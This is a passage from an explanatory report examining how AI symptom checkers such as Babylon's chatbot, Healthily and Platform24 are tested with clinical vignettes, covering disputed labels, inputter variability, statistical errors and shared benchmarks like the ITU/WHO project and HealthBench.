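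The result for diagnosis also depended on one doctor. Doctor B, who saw the most cases, listed the right condition in 64% of them, while the other doctors did so in 81% to 94% of theirs. Coiera calculated that without Doctor B the doctors beat the system on every measure of diagnosis. Johri responded that all seven were registered doctors who saw real patients, and that the system would still perform about as well as Doctors A and D. That comparison supports the claim that the system fell within the doctors' range, but not the claim that it matched their average. Leaving out Doctor B matters less for triage. It raises the doctors' safety only from 93.1% to 93.7% by White's standard, though by the first Babylon GP's standard it puts them slightly ahead of the system, at 90.8% against 90.0%.

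The doctors also worked in an unfamiliar way, questioning colleagues who followed a script and choosing diagnoses from a fixed list. Razzaki and colleagues acknowledged that the list could have helped the doctors, because it always included the right answer, or hindered them by preventing fuller answers. Johri said only that the paper had described the setting as "semi-naturalistic".

No real patients took part. GPs supplied the chatbot's information, which probably made its task easier than it would be with the public. Babylon used GPs because actors had played the patients in its earlier test, described in IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health*, and the researchers suspected that the actors had strayed from the script. Using GPs kept the facts consistent but made the test less realistic. Johri accepted that more studies were necessary and said that a larger, real-world one was under way.

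Babylon was involved in almost every part of the test. It chose the range of conditions, hired the doctors, and employed some of the "patients" and three of the four people who set the triage ranges. Coiera went too far in saying that the system had already been trained on the cases, since Razzaki and colleagues state that they kept the training and test vignettes separate. But the test included only conditions that the system covered. Open favouritism in the scoring seems unlikely, because Babylon's GPs judged the system more harshly than White did. A developer can influence a result more easily by choosing the cases, the rules and which numbers to publicise. Johri's reply did not address the role of Babylon's staff.

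Johri also said that the company had never intended to claim its system outperformed doctors in natural settings. The paper included that caution, but the publicity emphasised that 97% "compares favourably" with the doctors' 93.1%.

### The peer-reviewed version

Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020) reported the same June 2018 experiment in a peer-reviewed paper, *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*. In the summary, they now described the system as "comparable" to doctors in safety instead of "safer", although they still wrote in the discussion that it was safer on average. They dropped the exam test and included the vignettes, a conflict-of-interest statement and confidence intervals for the doctors' averages, but gave no intervals for the system.

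Baker and colleagues cited the *Lancet* letter and called for staged studies, from observation in clinics to randomised trials and monitoring after release. They also wanted agreed testing standards, and mentioned Babylon's part in the ITU/WHO project, in which companies help design the tests for their own products.

### Missed red flags in the public chatbot

David Watkins, an NHS cancer specialist, had been testing the public version of the chatbot since 2017 and posting recordings online. In several, he entered symptoms of a heart attack or pulmonary embolism and the chatbot told him he could deal with the problem at home, according to MedCity News' *Babylon Health’s CEO ‘Should Spend Some Time With Elizabeth Holmes’*. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11* describes another test, in which he entered identical heart symptoms for a man and a woman.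 The chatbot told the man to go to an emergency department and gave him information about heart attacks, but it advised the woman to see a GP within six hours and gave her information about panic attacks.

In 2020 Babylon called Watkins a "troll" and said that his 2,400 tests had revealed only 20 genuine errors. Those figures don't establish an error rate of 0.8%, because Watkins chose the cases himself and the company decided which errors were genuine. The recordings don't disprove the 97% figure either, since Babylon had not yet released the version it tested in June 2018. They do show that searching for failures can prove a dangerous error exists, though not how common it is. A fixed set of 100 mixed cases might easily miss such an error.

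In a letter to Watkins dated 4 December 2020, two senior officials at the UK's medical devices regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), wrote, "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share." Lintern (2021) reported in *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* that the letter also described some of the issues as outside the agency's remit. At the time, makers of such chatbots had to register them with the MHRA, but there was no approval process (MedCity News, 2021). Babylon responded that the regulator had made no public statement about the product's safety and had imposed no penalty. The MHRA later refused a freedom of information request about the company, citing a legal ban on disclosure, so the outcome of any investigation is not public.

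Babylon joined the New York Stock Exchange in 2021 and filed for bankruptcy in September 2023. The health company eMed bought Babylon's UK business, including GP at Hand. Powell (2026), in *Deceptive Stories About Scale*, attributes the failure to rapid expansion and overspending, so the bankruptcy is not evidence about how safe the triage advice was.

### What "as safe as a doctor" means

Giving doctors the same cases helps to show how much of the system's error is due to the test, because a confusing vignette or a doubtful label lowers everyone's score. Under the second Babylon GP's standard, the system's safety rate was 81% and the doctors averaged 75%. Without the doctors' result, a reader might take the 81% as a sign of a dangerous product.

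The doctors' score doesn't measure how they perform in ordinary appointments, where a GP can examine the patient, read the medical record, order a test or arrange to call back the next day. Role-play removes most of these safeguards, so matching doctors in role-play doesn't show that a chatbot could replace an ordinary appointment. The comparison is closer to telephone advice, where a doctor also relies mainly on what the caller says.

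Equal safety rates also don't show equally good triage unless over-triage rates are equal too. The review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* found that algorithms tended to give more cautious advice than health professionals, so a higher safety rate may often reflect that caution.

An average safety rate can also hide differences between doctors and between errors. The seven doctors' rates ranged from 88% to 100% by White's standard, so "as safe as a doctor" could mean as safe as the weakest, the average or the best of them. The rate also counts advice to see a GP next week instead of today the same as a missed heart attack. Doctors make different mistakes from one another, so a second opinion may catch an error, but a chatbot with a flaw in its rules may give the same wrong advice to everyone who enters the same symptoms.

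To claim equivalence, a developer needs to set a margin before the test for how much worse the system may be. Suppose the system and the doctors each give unsafe advice in 7% of cases, and the developer wants to show that the system is at most two percentage points worse. To have an 80% chance of showing this at the usual one-sided 5% level, the developer would need about 2,000 independent answers from each. Babylon had 100 answers from its system and 396 from the doctors.

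## Imperial College's 139 cases: how a second panel changed the score

In Babylon's test, the system's safety rate varied by 16 percentage points depending on which doctor set the standard. *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes* (El-Osta, Webber and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem by labelling the same cases three times. The team, at Imperial College London, tested a symptom checker called Healthily. Healthily's maker funded the study but had no role in the design or analysis.

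A roundtable of GPs affiliated with the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) helped write 139 vignettes in 18 categories, from cardiology to women's health. Most describe a new complaint in an adult under 65 who has no long-term illness and isn't pregnant. Each case came with up to three possible diagnoses and one of three triage levels: self-care, primary care or urgent care. The three sets of labels came about as follows:

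- The RCGP group wrote each case with a condition in mind and based the triage level on the most likely diagnosis.
- Three independent GPs saw only the text of the vignettes. The researchers asked them to base the triage level on the most severe diagnosis they had listed.
- The researchers then consolidated the two sets. They ranked the diagnoses by how many doctors had named them and took the triage level from the most severe one in the merged list.

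On average, the independent GPs agreed with the RCGP's triage level in 74% of cases. They also differed a lot among themselves. One put 83 of the 139 cases at urgent care, while the other two put 45 and 38 there. The RCGP put 32 there. Some of this is medical disagreement, but some must come from the instructions, since the two panels followed different rules.

### How one answer moves from wrong to right

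The vignettes are unpublished, but El-Osta and colleagues illustrate the rules with a patient whose possible diagnoses are, from most to least likely, indigestion, costochondritis (inflamed cartilage around the breastbone) and a heart attack. Suppose indigestion alone would call for self-care. The RCGP's rule then gives the label "self-care", and the independent panel's rule gives "urgent care".

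An app that sends this patient to hospital over-triages by two levels under the first label but is correct under the second, while an app that suggests a pharmacist is correct under the first label but misses an emergency under the second. The doctors could agree completely about the patient's chances of a heart attack and still choose these two different labels.

The second rule is better for a safety test, because someone has to rule out the heart attack. But it needs a minimum likelihood for a diagnosis to count. Almost any headache could be a brain haemorrhage, so without a minimum most headaches would be labelled emergencies.

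### How much the score rose

Six people each entered all 139 cases, for a total of 834 simulated consultations. The published results cover only 556, the number that four people would produce. The last column of the table below excludes missing answers.

| Label set | Correct | Incorrect | No triage answer | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCGP | 241 | 188 | 127 | 43.3% | 56.2% |
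| Independent GPs | 241 | 188 | 127 | 43.3% | 56.2% |
| Consolidated | 344 | 198 | 14 | 61.9% | 63.5% |

El-Osta and colleagues attribute the rise from 43.3% to 61.9% to the better labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of missing answers also fell from 127 to 14, and changing the labels doesn't change whether the app gave an answer. The researchers probably also counted the answers differently. The totals at each level barely changed: the RCGP had 22 self-care, 85 primary care and 32 urgent cases, and the consolidated set had 18, 87 and 34. The rise of about seven points among answered cases is a more cautious estimate of the labels' effect, although it too may reflect the change in counting.

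The identical first two rows are also odd, given how often the panels disagreed. They could be a coincidence or a copying error.

The headline safety figure has a clearer mistake. The paper reports "unsafe" advice in 28.6% of cases, which is the sum of 4.3% of the answers to primary care cases and 24.3% of the answers to urgent cases. Those percentages can't be added because they have different denominators. Overall, 48 of the 556 answers (8.6%) were under-triaged. The 24.3% is still correct, so the app's advice was not urgent enough in about a quarter of the answers to urgent cases.

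When people repeat a score, they can also leave out which set of labels it was measured against. In Imperial's own news report, *Study calls for improved methods of testing AI symptom checkers*, Stewart writes that Healthily matched the RCGP's recommendations 62% of the time. The paper gives that figure for the consolidated labels.

### What inputters have to make up

None of the six inputters, including the four the study calls experts, had a medical background. Their agreement on the app's triage advice was moderate (a kappa of 0.48), but lower for urgent cases (0.29).

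When a vignette doesn't answer one of the app's questions, the inputter must invent an answer or abandon the consultation. El-Osta's team made the invented answers more consistent by telling every inputter to assume, among other things, that the patient didn't smoke, took no medication and had not had sex in the past three months. These assumptions can make the patient less plausible. Ten of the cases were in genitourinary medicine, where recent sexual activity is often important. El-Osta points out in Stewart's report that the app's advice may be appropriate for what the inputter entered even when it doesn't match the label.

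*Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* (Meczner, 2024) examined the inputters more closely, using 114 of the same vignettes and the same app. Healthily funded this study too, and current or former Healthily employees carried it out. Three groups of three testers without medical training followed different instructions. One group interpreted the vignettes freely. Another received the main complaints to enter, in plain English. The group with the strictest instructions received those complaints and also had to decline any further symptom the vignette didn't mention, unless it was a synonym or broader category of one it did. For a patient with knee pain, they could accept "pain in leg" but not "pain on walking".

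| Instructions | Kappa for triage | All three testers got the same advice | Two got the same | All got different advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.51 | 48 | 56 | 10 |
| Main complaints supplied | 0.66 | 68 | 37 | 9 |
| Strict | 0.71 | 73 | 39 | 2 |

Stricter instructions seem to help a good deal, though each group used a newer version of the app, which may account for some of the improvement. Much of the variation came from the first step, where the free testers all chose the same main complaints, allowing for synonyms, in only 21 cases. When they repeated the task about six months later, they got the same triage advice in 50% to 60% of cases. Researchers can't detect this variation if only one person enters the cases.

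Even under the strict instructions, the testers got different results. Accuracy for the top diagnosis, not triage, was 43.9%, 50.9% and 57.0%, with an average of 50.6%. Meczner's team then compared each consultation with its vignette and found that in 15 cases no tester had entered the facts faithfully. The team repeated those cases and counted only faithful consultations, which gave an adjusted accuracy of 56.1%.

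The adjusted figure better measures the software on its own, but it is a worse guide to what users will get, since real people also misread questions and forget symptoms. A developer deciding whether to fix the medical model or the wording of the questions needs both figures. The crude figure and the gap between testers seem more relevant to deciding whether to release the software.

A study's conclusion can even reverse depending on who enters the cases into the apps. In the RepVig study by Kopka and colleagues, over-triage made up 56.6% of the apps' errors on the 2015 cases. On the Reddit cases, it made up 74.0% of errors when one student entered them and 52.5% when the other did. Based on the first student's entries, the apps would seem more cautious on the Reddit cases than on the 2015 cases, but based on the second's, they would seem less cautious.

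### Can more doctors fix the labels?

El-Osta and colleagues suggest adding more doctors' opinions until a final consensus emerges, but later evidence suggests that many cases will never reach one. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had 20 emergency physicians label 667 cases on a four-level scale, with five physicians per case. It classed 217 cases, about a third, as ambiguous because the ratings were too far apart. Another physician then reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the panel's median label in only six.

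A larger panel is still worth having because it limits the influence of one unusually cautious doctor, such as the GP who marked 83 cases as urgent, and shows which labels are firm. The collection includes the 45 cases from 2015, 11 of which ended up either ambiguous or on the boundary between two levels.

A second independent panel, which SCARF also recommends, shows how far a score depends on who labelled the cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example than El-Osta's. A language model wrote 112 psychiatric vignettes to fit preset triage levels, and a psychiatrist checked them. Fifty clinicians then labelled the cases again, and each case got five to eight ratings. The chatbots missed 5.5% of emergencies by the preset labels, but 8.1% in the cases that at least three-quarters of the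 clinicians rated as emergencies. The second panel therefore raised the estimate of a rare but dangerous error by about half. Overall accuracy was between 42% and 72%, depending on the chatbot, and nearly all the errors by the preset labels were over-triage.

Both panels need the same instructions for such a comparison to measure clinical disagreement. Even with a shared protocol, raters can judge the same case differently. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, which tested a version of the South African Triage Scale, the raters between them chose all four triage levels for nine of the 30 vignettes.

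Dropping the disputed cases leaves more reliable labels but an easier test, which is a reason to be careful with results limited to cases where all reviewers agreed.

A test can also accept a range of answers, as Babylon's did. Painter (2022), in *Online Symptom Checkers*, describes a patient with ear pain whose label is "see a GP within three weeks". An app that suggests a pharmacist within one week doesn't match the label, but its advice is probably safe and a reasonable use of the health service. Weilnhammer and colleagues accepted either of two neighbouring levels for 48 cases in which the clinicians were split between them, and only one level for 62. They left the other two cases out of this analysis.

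Ranges make the test easier to pass by luck. On those 110 cases, choosing among the four levels at random would score 36% on average, compared with 25% if every case had one correct answer. Ranges are also risky for the most urgent cases. If half the panel would send a patient to hospital immediately and the other half would wait a day, a range counts both answers as correct, and a system that always advised waiting would lose no marks. Testers could accept ranges for less urgent cases but report separately the cases where the panel disagrees about whether the patient needs emergency care.

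### Can better entries fix the inputter problem?

Testers can give the "not sure" answer that Kopka and Feufel propose only if the software offers it. Healthily's app required anyone with a cough to say whether it was dry or productive, but some vignettes didn't include this detail. Answering "not sure" also gives the system less information than most patients would, since people with a cough usually know whether they are bringing up phlegm.

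Adding the missing fact is better where possible. One vignette mentioned multiple sexual partners but not whether the patient used protection. All three testers in the strict group answered that the sex was unprotected, so Meczner's team corrected the vignette and ran it again. Babylon's role-play scripts already included additional facts to reveal only if asked. Case writers cannot anticipate every question, but they can use the gaps testers find in one round to improve the cases for the next.

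That example also shows a weakness of majority votes, because the testers agreed unanimously on something the vignette didn't contain. A vote nearly always produces a result, since at least two of Meczner's three testers received the same triage advice in 104 of 114 cases under the free instructions and in 112 under the strict ones. But it also leaves out the advice given to the third tester when that differs, and in real use that person might be a patient whom the app wrongly told to stay at home. It would be sensible to report the least urgent advice that any tester received alongside the majority result.

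The vote is at least easier to defend than counting a case as solved if any inputter gets it right, as the RepVig study did with its two students. That looser rule would have raised diagnostic accuracy in Meczner's strict group from 50.6% to 63.2%.

With a chatbot, testers can skip the inputter and paste in a complete description. Weilnhammer and colleagues had one language model write the patients' messages, then repeated the test with messages from another, which changed average accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. However, both models were told to include every relevant fact, and their messages were typically over 500 words long, so the result is weak evidence about patients who leave things out.

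### Benchmark or first filter?

El-Osta and colleagues conclude that vignettes are "largely unsuitable" for benchmarking symptom checkers, and recommend testing the checkers with real patients and comparing the results with a panel of physicians. Real patients would solve much of the inputter problem because they can answer questions about their own symptoms, but the labelling problem would remain, since physicians on the new panel could disagree just as much as those on the old one.

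The main argument for keeping vignettes is that they cost less than clinical trials. Painter expects them to remain important because developers update their products too often to run a trial each time. A fixed set of cases can show within days that an update has made the software miss heart attacks.

Vignettes therefore seem useful as a first filter, particularly if the pass mark depends on cases with firm labels. They are much less useful for ranking products that differ by a few points, because new labels or a different person entering the cases can move a score by more than that. In El-Osta's study, the app recommended self-care in five of the 136 answers to urgent cases. Whatever the overall score, someone should check whether the label, the entry or the app was wrong in each of those five.

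Passing the filter is weak evidence of safety. El-Osta and colleagues consider the vignettes unsuitable, yet they conclude that symptom checkers already work at "a safe level of probable risk". Their evidence for this comes from those same vignettes and from a single app that under-triaged about a quarter of the urgent cases.

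## Swedish cases built from reported triage errors

*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) uses cases based on real patients whom Swedish telephone services had triaged wrongly. Its labels come from a national protocol. Imperial's labels came from the opinions of panels, who judged patients invented by GPs.

People in Sweden often first contact the health service through 1177, a helpline where nurses follow a computerised protocol called Rådgivningsstödet (RGS). RGS has more than 180 symptom guides and five triage levels: "immediate", "promptly" (within a few hours), "acute" (within 24 hours), "planned" (the next free appointment in office hours) and "wait" (no assessment needed now). Most Swedish regions also offer an online symptom checker from Platform24, the Stockholm company where Ilicki and colleagues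 work. The checker runs on fixed rules based on RGS, so the same answers always produce the same advice.

### From 146 reports to 390 trials

Swedish care providers must tell the Health and Social Care Inspectorate about events that seriously harmed a patient or could have done so. The team searched the reports from January 2010 to March 2021 and found 146 about triage. It excluded 77, mainly because they contained too little structured information. The exclusions also included patients with extremely atypical symptoms, because the team judged that nobody following RGS could have prevented the error. The team turned the remaining 69 reports into vignettes.

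These vignettes are partly invented too. If a report left out the patient's age, the team usually picked one at random between 19 and 90. The team assumed patients were healthy and took no medication unless the report said otherwise. The inspectorate doesn't state what the right advice would have been, so three of the four authors, two physicians and a nurse, used RGS to assign each case a level.

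Seven physicians who had not helped to develop the software then played the patients. They didn't know where the cases came from or what the study was for. Each entered all 69 vignettes, for a total of 483 trials. The team reviewed the entries and excluded 93, leaving 390 trials of 64 vignettes. In these, the system's accuracy was 91% (95% interval 88–94%) and its safety rate was 94% (91–96%).

| Level under RGS | Wait | Planned | Acute | Promptly | Immediate | Accuracy | Safety rate |
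|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned (18 trials) | 0 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 61% | 100% |
| Acute (14) | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Promptly (64) | 0 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 2 | 75% | 78% |
| Immediate (294) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 283 | 96% | 96% |

Three-quarters of the trials involved immediate cases, so a system that always answered "immediate" would have scored 75% for accuracy and 100% for safety. Over-triage was possible in only 96 trials and occurred in nine. No case had the label "wait", so the test can't measure how often the software sends people with minor complaints to a clinic.

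The published intervals are also too narrow, because seven trials of the same vignette are not independent. All 25 under-triaged trials came from four vignettes. Four failures in 64 vignettes would give an exact 95% interval of about 85% to 98% for the safety rate.

Ilicki and colleagues warn against applying their figures to the system as a whole. *Factors affecting nurses’ acceptance of a digital triage platform*, a later study of the same service, nevertheless cites those figures as "high levels" of accuracy and safety when it describes the platform.

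### What real errors add and leave out

A case built from a reported error starts with a complaint that misled a trained nurse, often with serious results, whereas an invented case usually starts with a diagnosis and symptoms written to fit it. Björkman, Engström and colleagues (2021), in *Malpractice claimed calls within the Swedish Healthcare Direct*, analysed all 35 malpractice claims about the 1177 helpline from 2011 to 2018. Ten of the patients died and 11 went into intensive care. The most common reasons for calling were fever, abdominal pain and chest pain, everyday complaints that any triage system has to handle.

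Turning a call into a vignette can remove what made the call difficult to triage. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues listened to recordings of Danish calls that may have been under-triaged. In one, an elderly woman compared her severe abdominal pain to kidney stones, and her breathing was audibly affected. The call-handler suggested two paracetamol and rest. The woman later called an ambulance, whose staff treated the problem as chest pain. In another, a man with a gallstone suggested he might just be constipated. A vignette that said "severe abdominal pain, laboured breathing" would give the system a clue that the call-handler had missed, and leave out the caller's misleading explanation.

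The reports also leave out patients whom nurses triaged correctly, so the results cannot show that the software is better than nurses. The software got 91% of these trials right, and the nurses' score is zero only because the team selected their mistakes. Other nurses might well get most of the same cases right, and the software might fail on calls that nurses handled well. The helpline takes about 5 million calls a year, and Björkman and colleagues suspect that only the most severe injuries lead to a report.

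Data on ordinary patients have to come from other sources. Region Gävleborg's *Utvärdering av medicinsk vårdkvalité i tjänsten Min vård Gävleborg* (2023) covered all 13,573 cases in the first three months of a regional digital triage service. It found harm or a risk of harm in fewer than 0.5% of them, but a review like this can miss harm that nobody noticed. It also did not compare the service with nurses. Region Örebro län's *Digital triagering i primärvården* (2023), a systematic review, found no study that compared digital triage with telephone triage by nurses in real patients. Veeva's *Digital versus telephone symptom assessment and triage in primary care* describes a randomised trial comparing the two in 120 patients, but it is a feasibility study of whether patients follow the advice and does not test whether the advice is safe.

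Ilicki and colleagues defend leaving out the very atypical patients. They argue that the original telephone advice may have been reasonable given the symptoms, and that invented vignettes don't include such patients either. Their example is someone who called about a headache and turned out to have an inflamed neck tendon and a heart attack. It would be unfair to blame the software for missing that. But these patients use triage services, and the team accepts that removing them raised the scores.

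### Labels from the protocol behind the product

If RGS rates a dangerous symptom too low, the software gives advice that isn't urgent enough and the label counts that advice as correct, because both are based on RGS. The test can find where the software departs from RGS, but not errors in RGS that the software repeats.

This resembles incorporation bias, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes as the result of making the test under study part of its own reference standard. Incorporation bias inflates the test's measured accuracy. Platform24's case is milder because nobody used the software's answers to set the labels, but the bias probably still inflates its measured accuracy.

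The choice of cases also favours the software. In 18 of the 35 claims that Björkman and colleagues studied, one cause was that the nurse had not followed the protocol or had not used it at all. Software that always applies the protocol should avoid many of these errors. In three claims, which may overlap with those 18, investigators found fault with the protocol itself, and labels based on RGS would hide that kind of error.

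Ilicki and colleagues reply that doctors on panels often disagree, as those on Imperial's panel did, whereas RGS has been in use for almost 20 years and its owners revise it constantly. All public healthcare providers in Sweden use it. They add that RGS was written for nurses, so it is difficult to turn into questions that patients can answer, and it is unreasonable to expect a perfect match. This is a good defence of the narrower claim that the software reproduces the national protocol fairly well. Health services have reason to want that, since a patient should get similar advice online and by telephone.

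A panel could test whether the advice is also medically right by labelling the same vignettes without consulting RGS. The vignettes and labels are public, so a team with no ties to the company could do this. In *Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems*, Ilicki (2022) found that five of six earlier studies had authors with a conflict of interest and called for more independent research. The 2025 study used real cases, as Ilicki's review recommended, and guidelines as labels, as the review allowed. It lacked the realistic case mix and the testers without medical training that the review also recommended.

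### The 93 excluded trials

The team excluded 35 of the 93 trials because five vignettes were too vague to have a single right answer. One described a 26-year-old woman with a cough and a heavy feeling in her chest. The software asks whether she has trouble breathing at rest, when walking or only during exertion, and the right triage level depends on the answer.

In the other 58 trials, the tester had added or omitted a symptom. For example, one vignette described a woman with a painful, swollen arm after gallbladder surgery who had not taken her anticoagulants. Her label was "promptly", but a tester also reported sudden weakness in the arm, which raised the advice to "immediate".

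Ilicki and colleagues report an accuracy of 93% and a safety rate of 95% when the 93 excluded trials are added back. Both figures are slightly higher than without those trials because the team judged them against the symptoms that the testers had entered, and counted all 93 as correct. This suggests that the rules worked as intended on those entries, but it doesn't show whether the patient in the vignette would have received the right advice.

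The result is worse against the original labels. Accuracy over all 448 trials of the 64 vignettes would be 79% if the 58 trials with faulty entries all ended at the wrong level, and 92% if they all ended at the right one. Agreement between testers helps narrow this range. Gwet's AC1 was 0.77 across the 448 trials, which means that two testers who entered the same vignette got the same level about 80% of the time. Testers almost always agreed in the 390 trials that the team kept, so most of the disagreement must come from the 58 excluded trials. A rough calculation suggests that about 40 or more of these ended at a different level from the other testers' trials, which would put accuracy at about 79% to 85%. The safety rate could be as low as 81%, depending on how many of those trials ended at a less urgent level.

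Meczner and colleagues also set aside faulty entries in their test of Healthily, but they recommend that reviewers check the entries without knowing the expected answer. Ilicki's team examined every entry in the trials with wrong outcomes and checked those with right outcomes less closely. The team was therefore more likely to remove a trial for a tester's mistake if its outcome was wrong. They judged 87% of the 448 trials faithful to the vignette. In Meczner's strictest group, only 60% of consultations matched the vignette exactly, though those testers were laypeople and the standard was tougher.

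Real patients make similar mistakes. Inera's *Återkopplingsmanual* (2023), a manual for reporting suspected triage errors to Platform24, gives the example of a patient who said during triage that they had no trouble swallowing, then told staff in the chat that they did. Sometimes the questions cause the mistakes. For *Patients’ Experiences With Using a Digital Platform for Chat-Based Consultation*, Eriksson and Nilsson (2025) interviewed 23 users of the Swedish service. Participants complained that the symptom checker was too broad or too narrow and often failed to interpret what they entered. Healthcare staff in *Patient safety practices in an innovative digital landscape* saw a risk of wrong triage when a system doesn't check that the patient has understood the question. Staff could rephrase the question in a video call, which fixed rules can't do.

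### Tracing the under-triaged cases to their causes

Eleven of the 25 under-triaged trials came from two vignettes that RGS rated "immediate". Gaps in the software's medical content kept it from asking a necessary question, and in one trial it advised that no assessment was needed for now. A system with fixed rules reliably asks only the questions that its developers have included and linked to the right answers, so the claim by Ilicki and colleagues elsewhere in the paper that such a system "will never forget to ask a question" holds only for those questions. Developers can fix these gaps by adding the missing question or correcting the link.

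The other 14 came from a rule that Platform24 had adopted deliberately. Two vignettes with identical medical details described a child who was very thirsty or passing a lot of urine, which can be an early sign of type 1 diabetes. Under RGS, someone should assess such a child within a few hours. Platform24's rule extends this to 24 hours if the user denies seven other symptoms: confusion, headache, vomiting, fatigue, weight loss, abdominal pain and breath that smells of acetone. All seven testers triggered the rule in both cases.

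The testers' instructions probably contributed. Testers had to deny any symptom that the vignette didn't mention, and because the report was sparse, they denied seven. A real parent might have said that the child was tired, which would have kept the advice at "promptly".

The usual three-level scale could have hidden the problem, because "within a few hours" and "within 24 hours" may both count as non-emergency care. All 14 answers would then have been scored as correct. Ilicki and colleagues argue in their defence that testing on five levels is stricter and lowers the measured accuracy.

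Because the rules are fixed, a developer can trace the testers' answers to the line that lowered the urgency. Whether to change that line is a medical decision. A thirsty child with no other symptoms may be able to wait until the next day, but untreated diabetes can become dangerous quickly, and the exception relies on a parent noticing and correctly reporting seven things. Clinicians could remove the exception or apply it only when the parent is sure of every answer. The developer should then test the change on new cases, such as a thirsty child who is also tired, one whose parent isn't sure about weight loss, and one who has simply been running around in hot weather. Rerunning the old vignettes would show whether the change broke anything else.

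## Shared benchmarks: the ITU/WHO project, HealthBench and IyawoBench

Babylon, Healthily and Platform24 each went through a different test, so their scores can't show which product is safest. A shared benchmark would give every product the same cases and score the answers the same way. An attempt to create one began in January 2019, when a focus group on AI for health set up a topic group for symptom checkers. The World Health Organization and ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, ran the focus group. The topic group grew to 22 companies, including Ada Health, Babylon, Healthily and Infermedica. It had not tested any commercial products when it closed in 2023.

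### Toy systems and invented stomach aches

In earlier studies, people typed each case into each app by hand. The topic group wanted software to send the cases automatically, so that anyone could repeat the test regularly. It began with a deliberately simple version. According to ITU, a workshop in London in July 2019 led to a small medical model with 10 symptoms, 11 conditions that involve abdominal pain, and one further factor, a missed period. Companies wrote "toy" systems instead of connecting their real products, so they could start without exposing trade secrets.

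A later version added details such as where the pain was and how long it had lasted. A spreadsheet used one to three marks to show how strongly each symptom was linked to each disease. Software then generated simulated patients by choosing an age, sex and disease, and giving each symptom a 30% chance of appearing per mark, so a symptom with two marks had a 60% chance.

On 100 of these invented patients, Ada's toy system chose the right triage level 88% of the time, Infermedica's 85% and Healthily's 74%. A program that answered at random was right 18% of the time. These scores don't show how well the companies' real products work. Ada's toy system came first, as the group expected, because it made full use of the model that had generated the patients. The test mainly measured how well a program could work backwards from a patient to the spreadsheet.

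The group meant this stage to be temporary, but the pandemic drew many companies away, and only three were still active in 2023. The remaining problems were also harder than building the software.

### Describing one symptom to many products

Each company had its own vocabulary for symptoms, so no single file could describe a patient to all of them. The group lacked the resources to create a new vocabulary and tried SNOMED CT, an international dictionary of clinical terms. SNOMED CT focuses more on what clinicians record and doesn't cover everything patients report. It also offers several ways to record the same thing. For example, the term "abdominal pain" already includes a location, but a doctor can add a more exact one from a list of thousands. The group's first tool offered only vague labels, such as "subacute onset", for a symptom that began three days ago. The group later replaced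 these labels with a number and a unit of time.

Doctors therefore encoded the same patient differently. In early 2023, several doctors independently encoded the same three cases, including the two-year-old girl with a kidney infection. They then met several times to work out why their versions differed and whether the differences would change the products' answers. This resembles the inputter problem in Imperial's study, except that here doctors entered the cases.

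Each company would also have had to translate about 1,000 SNOMED symptoms into its own vocabulary. ITU calls the losses from both translations "mapping friction". When Ada's toy system received the same cases in SNOMED form, it named the right disease first in 56% of them, down from 79%, and its triage accuracy fell from 89% to 85%. ITU attributes the drop to symptom details that the translation didn't yet cover. A poor translation would also make a real product look worse than it is.

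### Test cases that work only once

The companies wouldn't hand over their software, partly to protect their intellectual property and partly because the systems were too complex to run elsewhere, so a tester would have to send the cases to each company's own servers. ITU concludes that a case must count as public as soon as the first system receives it, because the company could store it and tune the next version on it. The group therefore planned to test all products at the same time and never use a case twice.

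Using new cases for each round of testing is expensive. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take 300 emergencies, so if five doctors labelled each one, every round would need 1,500 new judgements. A contract could forbid companies from keeping the cases, but a tester would struggle to check that they complied.

The group also had a conflict of interest. Companies held much of the knowledge about how to test symptom checkers, and employees of Ada and Healthily led the work. ITU says that companies must not run the benchmark, and that neither the focus group nor the topic group could provide an independent organisation to run it. Companies also had little interest in appearing on a public ranking unless they came first. The group considered letting companies stay anonymous, which might have persuaded more to take part, but a health service can't use an anonymous ranking to choose a product.

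The group hoped to continue under a new WHO initiative. It still had to collect a proper set of cases, run the benchmark on real products and publish the results.

### From encoding symptoms to grading replies

ITU had called the translation between vocabularies "the hardest problem in symptom assessment benchmarking". Language models removed this problem because a tester can paste the same plain description into any chatbot. ITU also expected them to allow tests of whole conversations, including the follow-up questions, but doctors would still have to agree on the labels.

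But a chatbot's replies are also plain text, which makes them harder to score. The toy systems had to answer with one of four codes: emergency care, primary care, self-care or uncertain. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) includes ChatGPT's reply to someone who feels dizzy and asks what to do. The reply advises sitting down and sipping water, lists about a dozen symptoms that would justify calling an ambulance, and ends with four questions. A grader could reasonably classify it as self-care, emergency care or a request for more information.

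OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, grades each reply against a rubric, a checklist written for that conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries and that it contains 5,000 conversations on seven themes. Each checklist item adds or subtracts points, with points subtracted for harmful content. A reply's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

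Emergency referral is one of HealthBench's themes. The benchmark's rubric scores can be useful, but they don't directly measure how often a system misses emergencies, as an under-triage rate does. Suppose a checklist gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance now and 40 points for eight other good features, such as a clear explanation. A reply with all eight that never mentions an ambulance would score 80%, but triage researchers would count it as a missed emergency.

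Average scores also hide bad replies. The survey reports that models' worst-case scores were about a third lower, and that models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context. A user with chest pain may ask only once, so the average understates how much the worst replies matter.

### A model as the grader

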